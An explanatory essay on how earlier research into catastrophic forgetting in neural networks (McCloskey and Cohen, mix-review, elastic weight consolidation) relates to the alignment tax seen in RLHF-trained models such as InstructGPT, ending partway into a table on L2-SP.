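# What pre-LLM research on catastrophic forgetting predicted about alignment taxes

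## Forgetting, fine-tuning and the alignment tax

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of performance on an old task after training on a new one. Psychologists drew attention to it in the late 1980s, in networks far too small to handle language. The alignment tax is a much newer idea with several meanings, and here it means the drop in a language model's scores on other tasks caused by training it to behave as people want. For example, a model may get better at following instructions but worse at translating French.

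In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe the alignment tax of RLHF (training models on human preferences) as a catastrophic forgetting problem, and they look for remedies in the older literature on forgetting. If they are right, the researchers who studied forgetting in language models between about 2017 and early 2022 were already working on the alignment tax, mostly without using the name, and their results should have given some indication of how large it would be and what would reduce it.

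### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict missing or next words in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. In fine-tuning, developers then train the base model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

Classifying film reviews is a simple example of fine-tuning. A base model can complete a sentence about almost anything, but it has not been trained to sort reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones. IMDb, a dataset researchers often use for this task, has 25,000 labeled training reviews. During fine-tuning, the model reads a review and assigns a probability to each label. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the correct label would get a slightly higher probability next time. After a few passes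 through the reviews, the model can classify ones it has not seen. It needs so few examples because it already learned most of the necessary English during pretraining. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, and training on film reviews does not reward the model for keeping its other abilities.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by predicting masked words. Given "the film was so ___ that I left early", it predicts the missing word from the words on both sides. OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next word, so they see only "the film was so" and predict what follows. A GPT model can therefore write text one word at a time, and anyone can give it a new task in plain language. BERT generates text poorly, and researchers used it by attaching a separate small classifier to its last layer for each task.

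*How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), by Sun, Qiu and colleagues, shows the usual practice of those years. In their basic set-up, they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each of eight datasets of reviews, questions and news stories, updating all the weights, and tested each copy only on its own dataset. The IMDb copy misclassified 5.42% of the test reviews. Whether it could still have learned to sort news stories didn't matter in practice, because another copy did that.

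Sun and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as the erasure of pretrained knowledge during new learning. To look for it, they fine-tuned BERT on IMDb at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and measured the error on IMDb. Fine-tuning went well at a rate of 0.00002, but at 0.0004, twenty times higher, the model failed to learn even the training set. Lost pretrained knowledge may well be the reason, but steps too large for stable training would produce much the same curve, and they did not test whether BERT had kept any of its earlier abilities.

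An assistant is different because one set of weights has to serve every request. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors sort a set of customers' prompts by use. Of these prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Classification, the staple of BERT research, made up 3.5%. There is no separate copy of the model for translation or summaries, so if training for one purpose makes it worse at another, users get worse results.

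### Catastrophic forgetting

The name goes back to *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a chapter by the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen (1989). ("Connectionist" was psychology's word for neural networks of this kind.) *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviewed the work that followed and described McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They first trained a small network on the 17 "one's addition facts", the sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 "two's addition facts" and kept testing it on the old sums. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right.

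Some interference was to be expected, because people who learn a list of word pairs and then a second list with new partners for the same words also gradually forget some of the first. The surprise was how quickly and completely the network forgot. French's explanation is that training on the old sums brings the network to a combination of weights that gets those sums right. Training on the new sums then moves it to another combination, and nothing in the procedure makes that one work for the old sums. Using separate weights for each fact would avoid this, but sharing weights is also what lets a network generalize to new examples.

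The usual measure of forgetting is a subtraction:

forgetting = score on the old task before the new training − score on the old task after it

Suppose a base model answers 80 of 100 trivia questions correctly, but only 71 after its developers turn it into an assistant. Forgetting is 80 − 71 = 9 points. A negative figure would mean the model had improved.

The measured alignment tax depends on which model is used as the baseline. If a score falls from 80 to 76 in the first stage of training and to 71 in the second, the full loss is 9 points, but a comparison with the midpoint shows a loss of only 5. Lin and colleagues compare their finished model with one that had already learned to follow instructions, so their figures leave out any loss from that earlier stage. Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model. The two sets of losses are therefore not directly comparable,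 though both are called an alignment tax. The measured tax also depends on which old tasks are tested. In the training runs of Lin and colleagues, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell only later.

A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some of it. French describes a second measure, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Researchers retrain the network on the old material and measure how long it takes to relearn it. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases where more had been lost.

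Remedies for forgetting fall into three families. Rehearsal mixes old training data into the new training to preserve old skills. A second family penalizes the weights or outputs more the further they move from their old values. One example is elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, which protects the weights an old task depends on most. The third family keeps the old weights fixed and trains added ones. Lin and colleagues tried methods from all three families on the alignment tax, where the "old task" was everything a model had learned in pretraining. Earlier studies mostly had one old dataset and one new dataset of similar size, and could easily replay a tenth of the old data. Pretraining data is often not public, and it is so large that a sample four times the size of the RLHF data covered only about 0.01% of it.

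### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. It is needed because predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Given the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a base model may well continue with a similar request, because the web contains lists of them.

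Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them, still by predicting the next word. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their project and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Developers usually adapt these tasks from existing datasets. For example, they pair an IMDb review with the question "Is this review positive or negative?", and the model has to write the answer in words. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are collections of this kind. Developers then test the model on types of task they left out of training. Ouyang and colleagues report that studies consistently found gains on such tasks, both zero-shot, where the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot, where it contains a few.

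Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, as it did for InstructGPT.

1. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
2. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. It turns any answer into a single number.
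3. The first model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The third step provides no correct answers, so the model can drift towards any style of writing that the reward model scores well. Nothing in the training preserves a skill that earns no reward, just as nothing preserved the old sums in the 1989 experiment. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public benchmarks during this step and called the loss an "alignment tax".

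### The term "alignment tax"

The earliest use of "alignment tax" in Wiktionary's entry for the phrase is from a talk that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave at an effective altruism conference on 29 August 2019. Christiano wanted a word for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is merely competent, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The reading list in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry includes Yudkowsky's February 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, where AGI means an AI with general, human-like abilities. Yudkowsky was concerned with development time, not benchmark scores.

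Safety researchers still use the term in its broad sense. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry includes developer time, extra computing power and lower performance. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. Christiano was interested in strategies for dealing with the tax: society can persuade or oblige companies to accept it, or researchers can find ways to reduce it.

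In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. The development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, which he guessed was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time he wrote. The performance tax is the drop in score on some capability from the base model's score, Z, to the aligned model's. This is the subtraction from the trivia example, and it is the only one of the three taxes that research on forgetting could have helped predict. Leike would have preferred to express it as the extra computing power an aligned model needs to get back to Z. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one to reach Z, the tax is 100%. Published measurements mostly use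 benchmark scores instead.

The narrow sense of "alignment tax" appeared in print before InstructGPT. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured whether aligned models were weaker than raw ones, though they did not use RLHF. They gave the models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, as did fine-tuning the models to behave as if the prompt were there. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than either.

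Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. When a small model writes worse code with 14 conversations in its prompt, it has forgotten nothing, and its old score returns once the prompt is removed. Lin and colleagues equate the alignment tax with forgetting, but this holds at most for training that changes the weights. Even then, a lower score could have a cause other than lost knowledge, such as a new habit of giving long answers on a test that expects one word.

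### What counts as a prediction

Researchers who fine-tuned BERT, such as Sun and colleagues, were studying how to get a better classifier. As far as the published work shows, they were not trying to forecast RLHF, although the technique already existed. Ouyang and colleagues trace it to experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and by 2019 and 2020 others had applied it to text. Counting only explicit forecasts would therefore leave almost nothing to judge.

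The test is therefore looser. A finding counts as a prediction if it appeared before the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 and implies something about what followed. (OpenAI had announced the models on 27 January, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), but the March paper has the full methods and results.) Hindsight makes it easy to apply the word "implies" too generously. "Neural networks forget" is too vague to count, since any drop in any score would confirm it. A useful finding ties forgetting to some condition that post-training either met or did not.

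French's review describes an old finding by McRae and Hetherington that when a subject is highly regular, a network pretrained on a random sample of it no longer suffers catastrophic interference from later examples, presumably because they resemble what it has already learned. Language is highly regular and base models are trained on an enormous sample of it, so the finding implies that a pretrained language model should forget far less than the addition network did, at least while the new text resembles the old. The learning-rate experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that a lower learning rate preserves more, but it is weaker evidence because they measured only performance on the new task.

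A finding is "anticipated" if it pointed to the right effect under conditions close enough to post-training that a careful reader in 2021 could have drawn the conclusion. It is "partly anticipated" if it got the direction right but the size, cause or conditions wrong. It is "wrong" if it implied the opposite of what happened. "Missed" applies to things that mattered in post-training but on which the older research had no result, sometimes because researchers used a fresh copy of the model for every task, so the question did not come up.

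## Mixing pretraining data back in: dialogue models in 2019, InstructGPT in 2022

Unlike most researchers who fine-tuned BERT, those who built chatbots had a reason to check what else their models could still do afterwards. A chatbot that learned facts about films and politicians in pretraining makes better conversation if it can still use them after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data hardly mentions them. *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models* (He, Liu and Cho, 2019) tested whether such knowledge survived fine-tuning. A good part of it did not, but mixing some of the pretraining data into the fine-tuning preserved more. The final version of the paper appeared in 2021, and a year later OpenAI described nearly the same remedy for InstructGPT's alignment tax.

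### Forgetting in a chat model

The chat model was a transformer, like BERT and GPT, with one half that reads the conversation so far and another that writes the reply. He and colleagues pretrained it on 100 million sentences from news articles, about 2.7 billion words. In their main version, the model learned to predict the next sentence of an article from the few before it. They chose dialogue partly because replying to someone is a similar task, so skills from pretraining should be especially likely to carry over. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on three collections of conversations. The one they used most, Dailydialog, contains everyday exchanges and has 1.3 million words, about 1/2,000 as many as the news data.

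As the model got better at predicting conversations, it quickly got much worse at predicting news. Tianxing He and colleagues did not treat this as a failure in itself, because a chatbot doesn't need to write news articles. But they worried that the model might also have lost skills that would have made it a better chatbot, and they looked at two: knowledge of the world and attention to what the other speaker has said.

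Their remedy, which they called mix-review, is a form of rehearsal. In each pass through the conversations, they added a new random sample of the news data. One setting, the mix-ratio, fixes how large the first sample is compared with the conversation data, and a second, the mix-decay, shrinks the sample with each pass. Suppose there are 100,000 utterances of conversation, the mix-ratio is 4 and the mix-decay is 0.9. The first pass then includes 400,000 utterances of pretraining text, the second 360,000 and the tenth about 155,000. Training minimizes this sum:

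mix-review loss = loss on conversations + mix-ratio × loss on pretraining text

The loss is low when the model gives the correct words a high probability. If a change to the weights helps with conversation but makes news text much harder to predict, the second term rises and training tends to reverse the change. The second term stays the same if a change doesn't affect the predictions on news text.

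He and colleagues compared this with a penalty on the weights themselves:

penalized loss = loss on conversations + λ × (squared distance from the pretrained weights)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is the same for all weight changes of a given size, whether or not they affect what the model writes. Two simpler measures, freezing the bottom layers and randomly switching off more of the network during training, didn't help much. Mix-review was easy to tune, and a mix-ratio of 4 usually worked well.

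To test knowledge, they took 365 terms that had trended on Google in 2016, such as "iPhone 7" and "Deadpool", each with a short description. They prompted the models to talk about each term and scored the replies with BLEU-2, which here measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with the description. They also had people hold eight-turn conversations with the models about these terms, around 600 per model, and rate them. To test attention, they deleted 30% of the words in the conversation so far and measured how much worse the model then predicted the reply. If a model makes good use of the conversation, its predictions should get much worse. The results for Dailydialog were as follows.

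| Training | Knowledge (BLEU-2) | Human rating: knowledge | Human rating: consistency | Human rating: engagement | Rise in perplexity when words are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.347 | – | – | – | 105% |
| Conversations only, no pretraining | 0.124 | – | – | – | 28% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.162 | 2.82 | 4.28 | 3.84 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning with weight penalty | 0.226 | 3.18 | 4.60 | 4.18 | 46% |
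| Mix-review | 0.261 | 3.40 | 4.75 | 4.27 | 108% |

Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On ordinary held-out conversations from Dailydialog, the three fine-tuned models scored similarly: 11.54 for standard fine-tuning, 11.19 with the weight penalty and 11.07 with mix-review. Testing the models only on the new task, as most researchers did at the time, would have shown almost no sign of the loss.

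The fall in BLEU-2 from 0.347 to 0.162 exaggerates the forgetting, because He and colleagues prompted the pretrained model in the style of a news article ("here's some news about X") and the fine-tuned models in the style of a conversation. In an appendix, they report that the pretrained model scores 0.245 with conversational prompts. Compared with that score, fine-tuning caused a loss of about a third, which mix-review prevented entirely.

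Another result in the appendix is harder to explain. For models fine-tuned on film scripts, the third collection, mix-review scored 0.396 with conversational prompts, against 0.207 for standard fine-tuning. With news-style prompts, mix-review scored 0.212 and standard fine-tuning 0.207, both far below the pretrained model's 0.347. If mix-review only preserved the model's earlier abilities, it should have helped most with the news-style prompts, which resemble the pretraining data. It may have worked more by helping the model use its knowledge in conversation. The human ratings don't depend on the choice of prompt, though, and they favor mix-review by much more than the reported uncertainty of about 0.06.

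The replies show some of what was lost. Asked about Deadpool, the model with standard fine-tuning answered "it 's a popular movie", while the mix-review model named the lead actor, Ryan Reynolds. Both replies are better than the models' typical output, because He and colleagues picked the most relevant of 30 from each model.

The results on attention to the conversation are more mixed. When the researchers shuffled the words instead of deleting some, perplexity rose by 110% for the pretrained model, 41% after standard fine-tuning and 60% with mix-review, so mix-review did not restore most of the sensitivity lost in fine-tuning. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, mix-review made little difference in either test.

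To see how far fine-tuning had moved the models, He and colleagues then drew two maps with UMAP, a technique that places similar items close together on a flat surface. One map compared the models' weights, and the other compared the probabilities they gave to words in sample texts. The fine-tuned models lay very close to their pretrained models on the first map but far from them on the second, where the mix-review models had moved less. Flat maps distort distances, so this is rough evidence, but it fits the table, where the weight penalty preserved less knowledge than mix-review and made the model less attentive to the conversation than standard fine-tuning did. He and colleagues concluded that keeping the weights close to their old values may be a poor way to keep the old behavior.

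The mix-review model was easy to provoke into abuse, unlike models trained only on conversations. This drawback would matter more for a commercial assistant. When a user wrote "i will kill", the worst of the model's ten replies was "i will kill you". He et al. attributed this to pretraining, which makes a model respond more closely to the user's last message.

### PPO-ptx

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues ran into forgetting when their first RLHF models scored worse than GPT-3 on public benchmarks. Two of these, SQuADv2 and DROP, test reading comprehension. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage does not answer, and DROP requires some counting or arithmetic, such as working out which age group in a town is the second largest. Their solution was to keep training on GPT-3's pretraining data during the reinforcement learning. They called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they mean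 by "InstructGPT" in their paper. Customers got updated models, which OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method. PPO-ptx training maximizes the following objective:

average over the model's answers of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining texts of [ log π_RL(x) ]

Here π stands for the probability that a model gives to a text. The objective has three terms:

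- **The reward, r(x, y).** This is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own example answers score 0 on average.
- **The KL penalty.** This is a cost that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, in this case the supervised model from which the reinforcement learning started. Its strength, β, was 0.02. If an answer has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09.
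- **The pretraining term.** In this term x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the term is high when the model finds the passage probable. Its strength, γ, was 27.8. The models that Ouyang and colleagues call simply "PPO" have γ set to 0.

The first two terms cover only the model's answers to customers' prompts. More than 96% of the dataset was in English, so a model could become much worse at translating French while both terms stayed almost the same. The pretraining term covers the much wider range of text that GPT-3 learned from. This probably explains why even raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not restore the benchmark scores.

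Each episode of the reinforcement learning is one answer to one prompt. The team ran 256,000 episodes with eight pretraining examples for each, or about two million in all. They chose eight as a compromise, although it doubled the training time. With four, the model often still got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Early tests suggested that people liked the answers better with 32, but training took several times as long.

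OpenAI described this in its January 2022 announcement as mixing in "a small fraction" of GPT-3's original data. The fraction was small relative to all the data GPT-3 had been trained on, but pretraining examples outnumbered new ones eight to one during the reinforcement learning stage.

Ouyang and colleagues chose γ by testing a range of values on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Values of 20 or more eliminated the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP, but higher values also lowered the reward. A value of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes.

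### How much of the tax it removed

The table shows zero-shot scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and translation scores are BLEU, all out of 100. The HellaSwag score is the share of everyday scenes for which the model picks the right continuation. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
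|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| HellaSwag | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.807 | all, plus a gain |

Without the pretraining term, the model lost about a third of its score on SQuADv2, more than a third on translation and half on DROP. These losses are large, but far smaller than the total loss in the 1989 addition network. Adding the term restored most of the lost score on SQuADv2 and translation, but very little on DROP.

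PPO's loss on DROP was smaller when the prompt contained worked examples. GPT-3 scored 35.3, PPO 27.8 and PPO-ptx 33.3, so PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the loss. On SQuADv2, also with worked examples, PPO-ptx matched GPT-3. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, but they do show what form the answer should take, so much of the zero-shot loss on DROP may be due to the form of the model's answers.

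Some scores rose under RLHF. On RTE, where the model judges whether a passage supports a conclusion, GPT-3 scored 0.563, PPO 0.704 and PPO-ptx 0.668, so adding the pretraining term lost some of the gain. Sentiment classification and news summaries showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The pretraining term seems to pull the model back towards GPT-3 in general, which raises scores that RLHF had lowered but also slightly lowers those it had raised. HellaSwag is an exception, since PPO-ptx scored higher there than both GPT-3 and PPO.

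The remedy's other drawbacks were small. Contractors liked PPO-ptx answers about as much as PPO answers, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Even with its training time doubled, the largest PPO-ptx model needed less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

The published results also include a model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, which scored 57.7 on SQuADv2. That model had gone through the contractors' example answers 16 times, with no pretraining data. The PPO models started from a separate supervised model that had gone through the answers only twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The scores therefore can't show whether supervised fine-tuning caused about 7 points of the loss and reinforcement learning another 14. Even the "PPO" model, which serves as the case without rehearsal, had received a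 little of it earlier, so a model trained with none might have lost more.

Rehearsal at these settings also seems to have slowed forgetting without stopping it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest PPO-ptx model for twice as many episodes, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

Like He and colleagues, the InstructGPT team saw that old data can bring back old faults. They warned that the pretraining term may make bad behavior more likely where the pretraining data contains it, and suggested filtering that data. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, offer some evidence for this. Human raters judged most of the RLHF models more truthful than GPT-3. But the smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the version trained without the pretraining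 term was more truthful.

### The two objectives side by side

| | Mix-review | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|
| New task | Imitate replies from human conversations | Write answers that the reward model scores highly |
| Old task | Predict pretraining text | Predict pretraining text |
| Weight on the old task | Mix-ratio, usually 4 | γ = 27.8 |
| Amount of old data | Typically 4 utterances for each new one in the first pass | 8 examples per episode |
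| Change over time | Shrinks with each pass | Constant |
| Other limits on change | None | KL penalty |
| Purpose | Better conversation | Keeping scores on public benchmarks |

The second row is the same for both methods, because the loss that mix-review minimizes is the negative of the log probability that PPO-ptx maximizes. The weights of 4 and 27.8 can't be compared directly, because the first balances two losses of the same kind, while the second balances a log probability against a reward in arbitrary units. In mix-review, the weight is also the amount of old data. OpenAI set the two separately, so it could add more pretraining text to get a steadier training signal without giving the old task more weight.

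The main difference, shown in the first row, is that the chat model learned to copy fixed replies that people had written, while InstructGPT learned from its own answers and could drift towards whatever the reward model scored highly. The dialogue experiments did not show that rehearsal would work under that kind of training.

Even so, both the effect and the remedy count as anticipated. He et al. found that a text-generating model lost useful abilities from pretraining when it was trained for conversation. They also found that mixing in pretraining data preserved more of these abilities than penalizing changes to the weights did. A careful reader in 2021 could have concluded that a GPT-3 trained as an assistant would probably lose some abilities too, and that mixing in pretraining data was the first remedy to try.

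That reader could not have worked out the size of the tax, because a BLEU score against descriptions of trending terms can't be converted into points on SQuADv2, and the chat model was pretrained only on news. The reader also had no hint that translation and reading comprehension would suffer so much, because He and colleagues tested only abilities useful in conversation.

### Who cited whom

Nothing in print indicates that OpenAI took the idea from this research. Ouyang and colleagues cite no paper on catastrophic forgetting. They do cite a 2019 paper that Kyunghyun Cho co-wrote on finding evidence for question answering, but not the mix-review paper he co-wrote the same year. None of the 20 references in OpenAI's announcement is about forgetting either.

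One possible link is Sam Bowman, whom Ouyang and colleagues thank for feedback on the paper. Bowman had co-written studies of intermediate-task training, which means fine-tuning a model on one labeled task before the target task. Researchers in that area had recommended mixing in the pretraining objective as early as 2020. But Ouyang and colleagues don't describe his feedback, and they cite him only for benchmarks. They may well have found the remedy on their own, since training a model on more of the data it learned from is an obvious thing to try when it gets worse at what that data taught it.

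In December 2021, before the InstructGPT paper came out, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in a single sentence that large models may have small alignment taxes because they are less prone to forgetting. They cited *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020), which studied networks that classify images. In a typical experiment, a network learned to recognize five kinds of object and then five others, and its accuracy on the first five fell. Rehearsal and elastic weight consolidation both reduced this drop, and with either method the layers nearest the output changed less.

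Ramasesh and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. If the tasks are identical, the new training is more training on the old task. If the network represents them in entirely separate ways, changes made for one hardly affect the other. In between, the tasks share internal features but need different outputs. Assistant training plausibly belongs in this middle range. Customers' prompts are mostly ordinary English, which a base model handles with what it learned from the web, but the reward model scores different continuations higher than the ones found there. This reasoning extends a result about images to language, so it only explains why a tax would be unsurprising.

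Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) stated the connection more firmly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, another Anthropic paper, which appeared a month after the InstructGPT paper. Citing a newer paper by Ramasesh, they wrote that larger models are much less vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting, and that they expected this to help explain why their large models kept good scores after RLHF. They noted that OpenAI had mixed in pretraining data to avoid losing performance, which they had not done. Their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models still did better than the base models on zero-shot tests and equally well on few-shot ones.

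This is the best evidence against the view that RLHF needs rehearsal. The choice of tests may account for part of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Their large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. InstructGPT's largest losses were also on tests with written answers. The only benchmark both teams used for this comparison was HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice, and InstructGPT's PPO model lost less than 4 percentage points on it.

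By September 2023, a passing suggestion had become the main way of framing the problem. Lin and colleagues found that the tax grew as the reward rose during training, and wrote of an "alignment-forgetting trade-off". Some writers still distinguish the two ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "alignment tax" for skills that training has suppressed and "forgetting" for skills it has erased. One of its tests for forgetting is whether the model has become worse at predicting pretraining text. By that test, the chat model had forgotten after standard fine-tuning, and so had many of OpenAI's models in the runs with four pretraining examples per episode.

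### Rehearsal in recent research

Rehearsal is now a standard remedy in research on the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) calls the tax a form of catastrophic forgetting and lists rehearsal among the conventional techniques that researchers first tried on language models. Commercial developers may do something else.

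Newer methods avoid the need for the original data, which outsiders often can't get. In one, self-synthesized rehearsal, the model writes its own substitutes for the old examples. Anthony Robins proposed this idea for small networks in 1995 as "pseudorehearsal". According to He and colleagues, pseudorehearsal is the closest relative of mix-review, which differs in using the real data. Lin and colleagues got the best balance between reward and forgetting by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, so the poor results of the weight penalty in the chat experiments don't extend to every method that works on the weights.

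Training methods have also changed. Kim and colleagues describe direct preference optimization (DPO) as the standard way to train on a fixed set of preferences. DPO adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Its objective implicitly discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, much as the KL penalty does, but it has no equivalent of the pretraining term in PPO-ptx, so a developer who wants rehearsal has to add it. The best data to rehearse may have changed too. Kim and colleagues argue that models consolidate most of their general abilities during supervised fine-tuning, in which case examples from that stage could matter more than web pages.

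Their own method selects which new data to train on and leaves the old data alone. They sorted pairs of answers by how strongly the starting model already favored one answer over the other, then trained on each group separately. Forgetting, measured as the average drop on general benchmarks, was 0.08 for the group with the weakest prior preferences and 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 for the next three. The gain in agreement with human preferences was 3.33 for both the first and fourth groups. Their explanation is that if the model already prefers the right answer, more training changes the weights without teaching it much, and if it strongly prefers the wrong one, correcting it takes a large change. Pairs in which one answer was much longer than the other also tended to cause more forgetting. He et al. and OpenAI had varied how much old data to add but had not tried to choose new examples that would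 cause less forgetting.

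## Keeping the weights near their starting point

Rehearsal requires the old training data, which people outside a company often can't get. But anyone who fine-tunes a model has its old weights, and a second family of remedies needs little else. A model with unchanged weights has forgotten nothing, so small changes to the weights should cause little forgetting. The dialogue study casts some doubt on this, since its weight penalty preserved less knowledge than rehearsal did. However, that penalty treated all weights the same, unlike the best-known method in this family.

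### Elastic weight consolidation

A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different combinations of weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reasoned that at least one combination that suits a new task probably lies close to the one the network already has. To find it, their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimizes this loss:

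EWC loss = L_B(θ) + sum over all weights i of [ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)² ]

- **L_B(θ)** is the loss on the new task, B, when the network has weights θ.
- **θ_i** is the current value of weight i, and **θ*_A,i** is the value it had after training on the old task, A.
- **F_i** is the importance of weight i to the old task. To estimate it, researchers run the old network on old data and measure how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the log probability of the outputs. They square this sensitivity and average it over the examples. (The result is one entry of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix.)
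- **λ** sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, with importances of 9 and 1, and λ is 1. The new task requires the sum of the weights to rise by 2, and the increase can be split between them in any way. The table compares four ways to split it. The last column shows what the penalty would be if both weights had an importance of 1.

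| Rise in first weight | Rise in second weight | EWC penalty | Equal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Near the old solution, F_i approximates how steeply the old loss curves upwards as the weight moves, so the EWC column also estimates the damage to the old task. Raising each weight by 1 is the shortest move, so an equal penalty favors it. But its estimated damage is almost three times that of the third option, which moves the unimportant weight nine times as far as the important one.

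Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then on the same digits with the pixels of every image shuffled in a fixed way, then with another shuffle, and measured how well it kept its old skills. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell quickly. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting, but the network then couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. A replication with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), also found much less forgetting with EWC on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

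The second experiment is closer to RLHF because it used reinforcement learning. An agent learned ten Atari games in turn, returning to some of them, and scored up to 1 point per game, with 1 point for human-level play. Without EWC, its total score stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several. The agent also had a separate short-term memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters, which an assistant would not have.

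### L2-SP, mixout and RecAdam

Estimating importance takes old data, so later researchers mostly dropped the importance term and kept the distance.

The simplest version is L2-SP ("SP" stands for "starting point"), the same squared-distance penalty that the dialogue study used. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, tested it on image classifiers. They compared it with weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and with a version of L2-SP that adds back the importance term from EWC. They mainly wanted higher accuracy on the new task, but they also tested the fine-tuned networks on the old one.

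| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Old-task loss, weight decay | Old-task loss, L2-SP | Old-task loss, L2-SP with importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
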